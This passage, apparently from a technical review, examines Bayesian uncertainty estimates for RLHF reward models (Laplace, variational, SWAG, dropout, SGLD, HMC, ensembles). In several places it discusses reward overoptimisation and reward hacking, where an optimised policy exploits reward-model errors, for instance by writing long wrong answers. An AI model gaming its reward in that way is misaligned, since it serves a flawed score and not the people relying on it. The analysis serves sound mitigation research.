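This is direct evidence that a Laplace penalty can reduce overoptimisation, though from a very small reward model. It doesn't establish why the penalty worked. Yang and colleagues saw the penalty grow with N and took this as a sign that the variance was higher for unfamiliar responses, but the penalty would also grow with N if the variance simply rose with the score. They did not measure whether the variance was larger where the small model and the gold model disagreed, the test Gleave and Irving applied to ensembles.

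Some of the assumptions also hold only approximately. The reward model was trained without weight decay, so its final weights are not strictly the peak of the posterior that the Gaussian is meant to approximate. For the ensemble, the combined variance is the sum of the members' Laplace variances divided by the square of the number of members, which treats their errors as independent and ignores how much their scores disagree. Five members with a variance of 1 each get a combined variance of 0.2, however far apart their scores are. Since fine-tuned reward models share many errors, the combined variance is probably too low.

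### Other Gaussians, and dropout

Variational inference trains the Gaussian directly instead of fitting it afterwards. Every adapter weight gets a mean and a variance, each training step draws a set of weights from them, and training maximises

average log-probability of the annotators' choices − KL(Gaussian ‖ prior).

Here the log-probability is summed over all comparisons, and the average is over draws of the weights. This lets the mean move away from narrow peaks, which the Laplace approximation can't do. However, if the Gaussian has a separate variance for each weight and no correlations, its best fit to the posterior in the length and accuracy example is the same as the diagonal approximation, with a standard deviation of 0.28 instead of the correct 1.41.

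Stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG) records the weights at intervals late in ordinary training and fits a Gaussian to them. SWAG-LoRA does this for adapter weights. SWAG needs no curvature matrix, but the width of the Gaussian depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as on the data. It can also fail completely where data are missing. In the first two-feature example, no comparison produces a gradient on the weight for feature 2, so that weight stops at 0 and its recorded values have no spread. SWAG then gives a standard deviation of 0, where the Laplace approximation gives 1.0. Neither method is among the approaches to reward-model uncertainty that *RewardUQ* surveys.

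Monte Carlo dropout is easier still. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. If the developer leaves dropout on after training and scores a response several times, the scores differ, and their standard deviation serves as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* includes a version based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on comparisons. The score is a multiple of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π₀ and π give the model's probability of response y to prompt x before and after DPO training. Dropout acts just before the model's final layer.

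The trouble is that dropout's spread comes from the dropout rate and the trained weights, with no direct link to the number of comparisons. For a linear head with dropout rate q, applying the same random mask to both responses gives the margin

variance = q/(1 − q) × Σ θⱼ²dⱼ²,

where j runs over the features. With q = 0.1 and the weights of 1 and 0 from the first example, the standard deviation is 0.33 along feature 1 and 0 along feature 2. The ordering is the reverse of the correct one, because a feature the data never tested has no weight to drop. With 10,000 comparisons instead of 100, the Laplace standard deviation along feature 1 would fall from 0.20 to 0.02, and dropout's would stay at 0.33 if the trained weight didn't change. Deep networks are less simple than this, but the measurements are also discouraging. In the 2023 question-answering experiments, dropout never reduced the calibration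 error by more than two points on any of the six datasets.

### Heads that output a mean and a variance

A reward model can also learn to output its own error bar. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on responses that annotators had rated separately for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For each quality, the head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. If R is the annotator's rating, the loss is, up to a constant,

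log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²).

Suppose annotators rate a certain kind of response 2 half the time and 4 the other half. The loss is lowest at μ = 3 and s = 1, regardless of how many such ratings there are. The output s therefore estimates aleatoric uncertainty, as Lou and colleagues describe it. The loss does not constrain s for responses unlike the training data, so s is extrapolated there, like the network's other outputs.

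The extrapolation might still be useful. When Lou and colleagues gave the model arithmetic problems as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs, the variance was much larger than on ordinary prompts. They chose arithmetic because language models tend to be weak at it, and it also looks very different from ordinary conversation. The test doesn't cover the harder case of an answer that resembles a good one but exploits an error in the reward model. Lou and colleagues also found that discarding high-variance predictions raised accuracy on held-out data. That would happen even if s measured only disagreement among annotators, since responses with noisy ratings are harder to rank.

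The choice of loss affects whether the stated uncertainty is meaningful. Lou and colleagues also trained a version that draws a score from the Gaussian and minimises its squared distance from the rating. This version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, compared with 91.7 for the version above. But its average loss is (μ − R)² + s², which always falls as s shrinks, so training pushes the stated uncertainty towards zero whatever the ratings are. They therefore used the less accurate version for their uncertainty experiments. To capture epistemic uncertainty, they trained three such models with different seeds and measured the largest gap between their scores. This requires an ensemble, which single-model methods are meant to avoid.

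### Two Bayesian reward models from 2026

Some newer models have "Bayesian" in their names but put the probability distribution somewhere other than the network's weights. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that reads a few example comparisons in its prompt and adapts to the preferences they show. For each new pair it outputs a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, for the probability that one response is preferred. The distribution has a mean μ, given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and a concentration τ, with

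variance = μ(1 − μ) / (τ + 1).

A large τ looks like a statement that the model has plenty of evidence. Training, however, rewards one particular value of τ for every pair. The loss combines the fit to the annotator's choice with a penalty, of strength λ/N, for moving away from a uniform distribution, where N is the number of examples in the prompt and λ is now a tuning constant. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a pair is lowest at

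τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With λ = 0.1, the setting they chose, this gives τ = 12 with one example and τ = 82 with eight. Neither formula depends on the pair itself or on how many similar comparisons the model trained on. If annotators split evenly on a pair, τ stays the same and only μ changes. A real network won't reach the optimum everywhere, so τ may vary in practice, but the loss does not push τ lower where training data are scarce.

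Hong and colleagues tested the calibration of μ by reversing a fraction of the examples in the prompt and checking whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. The average discrepancy was 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64. This is good evidence that the model adapts in proportion to its examples, but not that τ indicates when it is wrong. In reinforcement learning, they multiplied the score by the confidence output. The resulting language model solved 53.8% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 51.4% with an ordinary reward model. The two reward models also differed in size and base model, and only one saw worked examples, so the gain can't be attributed to the confidence output.

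Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, place a distribution over some of the reward model's weights. Their backbone turns a response into random, non-negative factors, most of them close to zero. The score is a weighted sum of these factors, using a shared set of final-layer weights that are also random and non-negative. They assign aleatoric uncertainty to the factors and epistemic uncertainty to the shared weights, and train both by variational inference. The backbone's weights are fixed after training, so the epistemic uncertainty covers only the last layer.

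With 40,000 comparisons and a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters, the model's average accuracy on RewardBench was 72.5, compared with 64.5 for an ordinary reward model and 65.2 for an ensemble. On a test set where the worse answers are deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. These gains may well come from forcing the model to rely on few factors, which discourages shortcuts such as length. The main experiments don't test whether the spread of the scores predicts their errors. The spread of the factors is also only loosely Bayesian, because Duan and colleagues got the best balance by multiplying the penalty for departing from the prior by 0.00001, while the standard variational objective for these factors multiplies it by 1.

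### One peak, and features taken as certain

A Gaussian around one trained model describes only the weights near that model. Suppose the posterior for a margin has two equally likely peaks, at 3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A Laplace approximation at the first peak gives a preference probability of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for the margin, but the correct values are 0.5 and 3.0. Variational Gaussians and SWAG have the same limitation because they also settle around one peak. A linear head on a frozen backbone doesn't, because its loss has only one minimum, but it ignores uncertainty about the backbone.

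If the backbone maps two responses to the same vector, the estimated uncertainty in their margin is therefore zero, as it is with an ensemble of heads. Laplace-LoRA can give this margin a positive variance, because the two responses usually produce different activations in earlier layers and so have different gradients with respect to the adapter weights. It still ignores uncertainty in the billions of pretrained weights.

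## Sampling weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Fitting a Gaussian around one trained reward model assumes that the posterior is Gaussian, when it may be curved or lopsided. A sampler doesn't assume a shape, because it draws weights from each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Welling and Teh (2011) showed in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* how to do this with an ordinary training loop. Their method, SGLD, adds Gaussian noise to each minibatch gradient step.

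### A random walk that settles into the posterior

Define the energy of a setting of the weights as

U(w) = n L(w) − log φ(w),

with n comparisons, average loss L and prior φ as before. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−U(w)), so low energy means high posterior probability. The Langevin equation, which physicists first used for particles in a fluid, is

dw = −½ ∇U(w) dt + dB,

where dB is Gaussian noise with variance dt in every weight. The gradient term moves the weights downhill in energy, and the noise scatters them.

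To see why this leads to the posterior, imagine many copies of the reward model, each moving according to the equation, with density p(w). The gradient term moves copies downhill, a flow of −½ p∇U. The noise spreads them from crowded regions to sparse ones, a flow of −½ ∇p. If p is the posterior, which is proportional to exp(−U), then ∇p = −p∇U and the two flows cancel at every point, so the distribution stays the same. Under mild conditions, the copies approach this distribution from any starting point, and a single copy followed for long enough spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

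A computer has to replace the continuous motion with steps of some size e:

w ← w − (e/2) ∇U(w) + √e ξ,

where ξ is a fresh vector of standard normal numbers. Each step needs the gradient on all n comparisons. SGLD estimates that gradient from a random minibatch of b comparisons instead.

### The update for a reward model

With a Gaussian prior of precision λ, the SGLD update for a reward model is

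w ← w + (e/2) [ (n/b) Σ (1 − pᵢ) ∇mᵢ − λw ] + √e ξ.

The sum runs over the minibatch, mᵢ is the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one, and pᵢ = σ(mᵢ) is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives confident mistakes the most weight in training. The factor n/b scales the minibatch sum up to the size of the full dataset. The prior term, which pulls the weights towards zero, isn't scaled because the prior enters the posterior only once.

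The injected noise has a standard deviation of √e, so it shrinks more slowly than the gradient step. Making e 100 times smaller makes the gradient step 100 times smaller but the noise only 10 times smaller.

Because most training code averages the loss, a learning rate of η corresponds to e = 2η/n. With 50,000 comparisons and a learning rate of 0.00001, e is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.00002. A developer who forgets to divide by n and sets e = 2η samples the posterior that a single comparison would give.

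### Running the sampler

SGLD usually starts from the trained reward model, which already has low energy, and the developer discards the early steps, known as the burn-in. The training loss should rise during burn-in, because typical draws from a high-dimensional posterior lie away from its peak. For a Gaussian posterior over d weights, U settles on average d/2 above its minimum. For a linear head with 4,096 weights and 50,000 comparisons, that is about 0.04 per comparison. Burn-in ends when the loss and the margins on a set of test pairs stop drifting.

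After that, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, because neighbouring steps give nearly identical networks and saving all of them would waste storage. Each saved set is a draw, and the whole run is a chain. Running several chains with different random seeds, and preferably different starting points, lets the developer check them against one another.

For a new comparison, the developer averages the preference probabilities from the draws and uses the standard deviation of the draws' margins as the epistemic uncertainty.

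When new comparisons arrive, the chain can continue from its last draw instead of starting again. Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, studied this approach for a system that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward. They proved that a fixed number of SGLD steps per round, with a fixed minibatch size, can limit the total loss from bad choices to logarithmic growth over time. They also cite a proof that a constant error in the sampled posterior can make that loss grow linearly. Their guarantee requires simple reward models whose log-likelihoods are concave in the weights, a condition neural networks don't meet.

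### The two errors of a constant step

In practice, most users keep the step size e constant, so the chain settles into a distribution that differs from the posterior. One error comes from discretisation, because the update ignores how the gradient changes during a step. The other comes from the minibatch gradient, whose random error adds to the injected noise.

A single weight shows the size of both. Let the posterior be a Gaussian with mean 0 and precision A, so that the true variance is 1/A, and let the minibatch gradient have variance s. The update becomes

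w ← (1 − eA/2) w + noise of variance e + e²s/4.

In the long run the variance V must stay the same from one step to the next, so V = (1 − eA/2)² V + e + e²s/4. Solving for V gives

V = (1 + es/4) / (A(1 − eA/4)).

Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015) derive this formula, in different notation, in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. The es/4 in the numerator comes from gradient noise, and the eA/4 in the denominator comes from discretisation. Both make the variance too large, but the mean is correct.

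If A = 100 and s = 1,000, the true variance is 0.010. A step size of 0.004 gives a variance of 0.022, more than twice the correct value, and gradient noise causes nearly all of the excess. A step size of 0.0004 gives 0.011, but each step then removes only 2% of the influence of the chain's current position instead of 20%, so the chain takes about ten times as many steps to produce a fresh draw.

The effective sample size expresses this cost. It is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well, and for T correlated draws it is

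T / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)),

where ρₖ is the correlation between draws k steps apart. Here ρₖ is 0.8 to the power k for the larger step and 0.98 to the power k for the smaller one.

Another option is to use a larger minibatch instead of a smaller step. When a model fits its data well, s is roughly (n/b) × A, a relationship Welling and Teh use, so this example corresponds to minibatches of about a tenth of the dataset. A step on the full dataset would take about ten times the compute and have no gradient noise.

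| Setting | Sampled variance (true value 0.010) | Effective draws for the compute of 10,000 minibatch steps |
|---|---|---|
| Minibatch, e = 0.004 | 0.022 | 1,100 |
| Minibatch, e = 0.0004 | 0.011 | 100 |
| Full dataset, e = 0.004 | 0.011 | 110 |

Small minibatches of any size don't reduce the computation needed for the same accuracy. Keeping the inflation from gradient noise to 10% requires e = 0.4b/(nA), and one effectively independent draw then takes about 10n/b steps, or ten passes through the data. Welling and Teh reached the same scaling by a rougher argument and concluded that the method is "not a silver bullet". The method's advantage is in burn-in, when the chain moves towards good weights as efficiently as ordinary training does.

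### What the theory guarantees

Welling and Teh shrink the step size towards zero. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the chain can reach any region, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the gradient noise dies out. SGLD behaves like an optimiser early on, when gradient noise dominates, and samples from the posterior later, once the injected noise dominates. In their demonstration, SGLD accurately recovered a two-peaked posterior over two parameters, but it took a million steps (10,000 passes through 100 data points with a minibatch size of one).

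For a constant step, Vollmer and colleagues bound the mean squared error of an average over K steps by

C × (e² + 1/(Ke)),

where C depends on the minibatch size. The first term is the squared bias, which no amount of running removes, and the second is the random error from a finite chain. The best step size shrinks as K to the power −1/3, and the squared error then falls as K to the power −2/3. A thousand times more steps reduces it by a factor of 100, where an unbiased sampler would gain a factor of 1,000. The best decreasing schedule has the same rate.

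More data can make the problem worse when the step size is set in proportion to 1/n, a common practice, where n is the dataset size. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) proved in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that, with this step size and a fixed minibatch size, SGLD's long-run distribution approaches that of stochastic gradient descent without injected noise as n grows. In Bayesian linear regression, the distance between SGLD's long-run distribution and the posterior does not shrink to zero.

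The one-weight formula shows why. With 100 times as much data, A becomes 10,000, s becomes 10 million and e becomes 0.00004. The true variance falls to 0.0001, but the sampled variance is 0.0112, and 99% of that would remain if the developer removed the injected noise. The spread of the draws then mostly reflects the learning rate and minibatch size, which is also a weakness of SWAG. Brosse and colleagues confirmed the pattern in logistic regression with up to 100,000 data points. The developer can correct this by shrinking the step faster than 1/n, enlarging the minibatch, or both, but the total computation is proportional to n in every case.

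A newer analysis is more favourable to minibatches. In *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) compare SGLD with full-data Langevin steps at a fixed accuracy ε. They find that, up to constant factors, full-data steps take less compute only when n is below 1/ε and the minibatch is a small enough fraction of the data. With 50,000 comparisons, minibatches of 64 and ε = 0.01, SGLD needs about 1/500 of the compute by their formulas. But ε is an absolute error, and the posterior narrows as data accumulate. In this example its width, in their units, is on the order of 1/√50,000, or 0.004, which is less than half of ε. The saving in compute therefore applies to locating the posterior but not to measuring its width, which an uncertainty estimate needs.

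### Assumptions that neural networks break

Most of these theorems assume that the gradient of U changes at a bounded rate (a Lipschitz condition) and that U curves upwards in every direction, at least far from the centre. A linear head on a frozen backbone with a Gaussian prior satisfies both conditions. The result of Brosse and colleagues also assumes that the curvature grows with n in every direction, which is false if no comparison tests some feature.

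Deeper networks multiply weights together, which breaks the assumptions. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and outputs their product, and let U = 50(uv − 1)². Every pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly, so the minimum is a curved valley instead of a point. The gradient also grows with the cube of the weights. With e = 0.004 and no noise, a chain at u = v = 1.5 moves back towards the valley, but in one at u = v = 4, both weights jump to −8, then to 93, and the chain diverges. A LoRA adapter has the same structure. It adds the product of two small matrices to each pretrained matrix, so doubling one small matrix and halving the other doesn't change any score.

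In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) prove the general version for networks with any number of linear layers trained on squared error. With two or more layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree four or higher, which violates the conditions for the standard convergence results. They also cite a proof that Langevin steps diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly. The Bradley–Terry loss grows more slowly, since its slope with respect to the margin never exceeds 1, but its curvature in the weights is still unbounded when the margin is a product of weights.

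"From Global to Local: A Scalable Benchmark for Local Posterior Sampling" argues that the realistic goal is to sample well near one trained network, and it adds a quadratic penalty to keep the chain there. Its benchmark uses deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which theory gives the exact rate at which the volume of weights below a loss threshold grows as the threshold rises. SGLD estimated this rate correctly on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs diverged at those step sizes. No existing theorem explains why local sampling works as well as it does.

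### Common repairs

Decreasing the step size removes the bias in the limit, but the chain moves less with each step. Later draws are more correlated, so Welling and Teh weight each draw by its step size when averaging.

Variance reduction attacks the gradient noise directly. The developer computes the full-data gradient once at the trained weights ŵ, and afterwards uses minibatches only to estimate how the gradient has changed since:

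ĝ(w) = ∇(nL)(ŵ) + (n/b) Σ (∇ℓᵢ(w) − ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ)),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on comparison i. Near ŵ the two minibatch terms almost cancel. Nemeth and Fearnhead (2019), in *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*, explain that the gradient's variance then grows in proportion to n instead of n². Brosse and colleagues prove that this version does approach the posterior as data accumulate. Far from ŵ, however, the variance can exceed that of the simple estimate. The method also needs ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ) for every comparison in the minibatch. Storing these gradients for 50,000 comparisons takes about 200 million numbers for a head with 4,096 weights and 300 billion for an adapter with 6 million, so for an adapter the developer would more likely recompute them, roughly doubling the compute per step.

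Another option is to inject less noise, so that the injected and gradient noise together have variance e. In the one-weight example with e = 0.004, the gradient noise alone already has this variance, so no noise is injected. This correction requires knowing s, and Nemeth and Fearnhead describe estimating s accurately enough as an open problem.

Momentum helps a chain travel further before it turns back. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the weights a velocity v:

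v ← v − (e/2)(∇U(w) + cv) + √(ec) ξ, and w ← w + (e/2) v.

The friction c is essential. Without it, the noise in the minibatch gradients keeps adding energy and the chain diverges.

Preconditioning gives each direction its own step size. This matters especially for reward models because they are most uncertain in directions the comparisons barely test, and plain SGLD explores those directions most slowly. In the earlier two-feature head, the posterior precision was 26 for the tested feature and 1 for the untested one. With e = 0.01, each step closes on average 13% of the gap to the posterior mean along the tested feature, but only 0.5% along the untested one. Twenty steps after starting from the trained weights, the standard deviation along the untested feature is 0.43 instead of 1.0. With minibatches of ten, the standard deviation along the tested feature would be about 0.26 instead of 0.20,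 so the ratio between the two would be less than two to one instead of five to one.

A preconditioned update multiplies the gradient by a matrix M and gives the injected noise covariance eM. Setting M to the inverse of the curvature matrix would make both features mix at the same rate. Dividing each weight's step by the recent root-mean-square size of its gradient, as the optimiser RMSProp does, takes less computation. The noise has to be rescaled along with the gradient, so adding ordinary noise to an adaptive optimiser does not sample the posterior. If M changes with the weights, the exact update also needs a correction term. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers, and RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD did best overall. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and it failed obviously when the step was too large. In a small transformer, plain SGLD could return plausible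 but wrong estimates with no warning sign.

Low-precision number formats can undo these repairs. Zhang, Wilson and De Sa (2022) found in *Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that rounding the stored weights after every step can cause smaller steps to take the chain further from the posterior. With representable values 1/8 apart, unbiased random rounding adds a variance of up to 0.004 per step, ten times the variance of the injected noise at e = 0.0004. Keeping a full-precision copy of the weights solves the problem, as does a rounding rule that preserves the intended variance of each step.

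### Checking the chains

The standard check compares several chains. For some quantity of interest, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. For long chains, the statistic

R̂ = √((W + V) / W)

is close to 1 if all of them explore the same region, and many statisticians ask for a value below 1.01. The effective sample size then shows how many independent draws the chains are worth.

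Both checks should use margins instead of weights. In the product network, one chain might stay near u = 2 and v = 0.5 and another near u = 0.5 and v = 2. Their weights would differ, but their predictions would be identical. Raw scores have a similar problem because each chain's scores can drift by a constant that no comparison constrains.

The results of the checks also depend on which pairs are used. In the two-feature head, margins between responses that differ only in the tested feature pass both checks about 26 times sooner than margins that depend on the untested feature. Held-out comparisons from the training source are mostly like the faster pairs. A developer who wants to trust the uncertainty on unfamiliar responses therefore has to run the checks on unfamiliar pairs, including responses from an optimised policy.

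Chains can pass both checks and still be wrong, because the checks compare the chains only with one another. With e = 0.004, chains in the one-weight example agree perfectly and have a large effective sample size, although their variance is more than double the true value. This biased setting scores better on these measures than the accurate one. Nemeth and Fearnhead consider the standard diagnostics unsuitable for tuning such samplers and turn to the kernel Stein discrepancy, which compares the draws with the posterior using the gradient of its log density at each draw. A simpler test is to halve the step size and see whether the spread of the margins changes. In the example, halving 0.004 lowers the variance from 0.022 to 0.016, a clear warning, while halving 0.0004 lowers it by only 5%. On a linear head, the developer can also compare the spread with the Laplace approximation, which should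 be nearly exact when there are many comparisons.

None of these tests can detect a region that no chain has visited. In the earlier example of a margin with equal peaks at 3 and −3, two chains that start on different peaks give an R̂ of about 21. If both start from the same trained reward model, they may stay near 3 for the whole run, and R̂ will then be close to 1. Halving the step size will change little, and the gradients at the draws contain almost no information about how much probability lies around −3.

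## Posteriors with many modes

A chain that stays near one trained reward model misses every other mode of the posterior. How much this matters depends on what the networks in those modes compute. Many compute the same rewards as the trained model, but others, which fit the comparisons equally well, score new responses differently.

### Copies and rivals

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every score unchanged. A layer with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000! possible orderings (a number with 2,568 digits), all with the same posterior probability under an ordinary Gaussian prior. Smith and Le (2017) note in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that a calculation of a model's total probability has to account for these copies. They don't affect predictions, because averaging over one copy gives the same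 answer as averaging over all of them. Visiting several copies can even mislead, because networks with very different weights may look diverse while computing the same function, as D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) warn in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*.

Missing a rival solution can cause serious errors. Suppose the preferred answer in every training comparison is both longer and correct. One reward model might learn to score length and another correctness, and both could give every training pair a margin of 3. Now compare a long wrong answer with a short correct one. The length model gives the wrong answer a margin of 3 and a preference probability of 0.95, while the correctness model gives it a margin of −3 and a probability of 0.05. These are the two peaks of the earlier example, and a chain that stays near the length model would confidently prefer the wrong answer.

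With a linear head, the posterior here would have only one mode, on a long ridge that peaks where length and correctness each have a weight of 1.5. Depth can split the ridge. Suppose each feature affects the score through the product of three weights, and every weight has a standard normal prior. The prior adds half the sum of the squared weights to the energy. Getting a total effect of 3 from one feature takes three weights of 1.44, which add 3.12. Splitting that effect equally between the two features takes six weights of 1.14, which add 3.93. The network that uses both features fits the data equally well, but its posterior density is lower by a factor of 2.25, so the two single-feature networks sit on separate peaks.

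The peaks rarely have equal probability. Smith and Le use a Laplace approximation in which the probability of a mode is proportional to

exp(−U_min) / √(κ₁ κ₂ κ₃ …),

where U_min is the lowest energy in the mode and the κ's are the curvatures there. Broad modes therefore count for more. If two modes fit equally well but one is 10% more curved in each of 1,000 directions, it has about 5 × 10²⁰ times less probability. Finding a rival reward model doesn't tell a developer how much weight it deserves.

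### Curved valleys

A Gaussian can fit even a single mode badly. In the earlier two-weight network, which outputs the product uv and has energy 50(uv − 1)², the low-energy weights form a curved valley. Adding a standard normal prior puts one peak at u = v = 0.995, where the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of 0.71 along the valley. Two standard deviations from that peak, at u = 1.995 and v = −0.005, the output is about 0 instead of 1. The energy there is 52 above the minimum, compared with 2 under the Gaussian approximation. Laplace-LoRA avoids such draws by linearizing the score, but a linearized model can't represent the valley's curve.

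LoRA adapters have many flat directions of this kind. A rank-8 adapter passes information through eight internal channels. Rotating the channels in one of its two matrices and undoing the rotation in the other changes neither the scores nor the probability under a Gaussian prior. This gives 28 exactly flat directions for every pretrained matrix the adapter modifies.

### The closest look at a true posterior

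*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) is still a useful reference because it prioritised accuracy over saving compute. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the weights a random velocity, follows their motion over a long path using full-dataset gradients, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint. The accept-or-reject step removes the discretisation error that SGLD leaves, and using full-dataset gradients removes the minibatch noise.

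The main networks were a 20-layer image classifier (ResNet-20) and a small text classifier for film reviews. The computation ran on 512 of Google's TPUv3 devices. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, each draw took 70,248 gradient steps, and each step was a full pass through 40,960 images. Three chains produced 720 draws after burn-in and used as much compute as more than 60 million passes of ordinary training.

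One long chain did almost as well as two or three shorter ones with the same total compute. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews, but it was very large for some weights. A two-dimensional slice of the posterior through three draws from one chain showed three apparently separate peaks. The chain had moved between these peaks, so they are probably connected through directions outside the slice. A single connected region can therefore contain networks that make quite different predictions.

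This doesn't rule out regions that all three chains missed, as the paper acknowledges. The chains also agreed less on unfamiliar inputs. One chain chose the same label as the other two combined on 94.0% of ordinary test images but only 86.0% of images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

The HMC draws then served as a standard for judging methods that need far less compute. "Match" in the table is the share of images on which a method chose the same label as HMC. HMC's own score compares one chain with the other two.

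| Method | Accuracy | Match | Accuracy, corrupted | Match, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Variational Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

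The ensemble and SGLD were about equally close to HMC. Measured on the full probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, their average distances from HMC were 0.115 and 0.110, compared with 0.136 for the variational Gaussian. More surprisingly, although HMC had the best accuracy on ordinary images, it did no better than a single trained network on corrupted ones (fourth column) and clearly worse than every other approximation.

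### Why the accurate posterior failed on corrupted images

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains the failure. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always zero. The first-layer weights on those pixels never affect a training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each posterior draw gives them random values. When noise makes the corner pixels nonzero, these random weights disturb the rest of the network. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, so the trained network ignores the corners.

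They proved the same for any linear dependence among the inputs, meaning a weighted sum of the input features that is constant across the training data. To test this, they added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The Bayesian network's accuracy fell sharply, while the trained network's hardly changed. Noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most affected both about equally. A prior that allows little variance in the untested directions made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles in most of the tests but did not remove the problem entirely.

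Reward models are vulnerable to the same failure, because optimisation pushes responses outside the range of the training comparisons. If length and correctness always go together in training, the difference between them is constant, and a policy that learns to write long wrong answers changes that difference. The experiments used small image classifiers, so applying the result to reward models is an inference.

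Suppose a hidden unit outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, and its input on familiar responses is 1. An unfamiliar feature of size 3 adds 3w to the input, where w still follows its standard normal prior. Across the posterior, the unit's average output rises from 1 to 1.76 because the unit replaces negative inputs with 0. If the unit has a positive weight in the score, the unfamiliar response gets a higher average score without any evidence that it is better. The standard deviation of the unit's output also rises, from 0 to 2.08, so subtracting one standard deviation from the average gives −0.32. In an ensemble whose members all have w = 0, the unit outputs 1 with a standard deviation of 0.

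In this example, accurate sampling makes the average score worse and the warning stronger. The image experiments weakly support this. HMC's confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers slightly better than an ensemble's, with a score of 0.88 against 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who samples the posterior and uses only the mean score could therefore do worse than with an ordinary reward model. A linear head on a frozen backbone largely avoids this problem, because the random weights average out and affect only the spread.

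### Do ensembles approximate the posterior?

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* and *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* both treat an ensemble of separately trained networks as a form of Bayesian averaging. Both also note that the members' predictions converge as data accumulate, as predictions from posterior samples would. The comparison with HMC supports this view, since an ensemble came about as close to HMC as SGLD did, and SGLD was designed to sample the posterior.

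In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that a deep ensemble samples from the posterior. They prove that, in an idealized version of training, each ensemble member reaches a given minimum with a probability equal to the share of random starts that lead there. That share need not match the posterior. For example, length may be easier to learn than correctness, so that 70% of starts lead to the length model even though it has only 20% of the posterior probability. A large ensemble then gives the long wrong answer a preference probability of 0.68, while the posterior gives it 0.23. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) adds that different starts may end in the same mode, which the ensemble then counts more than once.

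Two changes to training would restore the guarantee in theory. One adds Langevin noise to each ensemble member's updates. The other, from D'Angelo and Fortuin, adds a force that pushes members apart. They show that the members then converge to the posterior as their number goes to infinity. Pushing the weights apart may only produce permuted copies of the same network, so they also apply the force to the networks' outputs. On a small regression problem, that version came closer to HMC than plain ensembles did, especially in gaps between the data points.

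The theoretical advantage is hard to find in practice. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles, ensembles with Langevin noise, and ensembles with both noise and repulsion on eight regression datasets. Plain ensembles gave the best predictions on three, noise alone on three, and the combination on two. They attribute this to a network having far more minima than an ensemble has members. In a one-dimensional example with 2,000 minima and 20 members, 16 members each ended up alone in a minimum under all three methods. Noise moves each member around within its own minimum but doesn't correct how the members are spread across minima.

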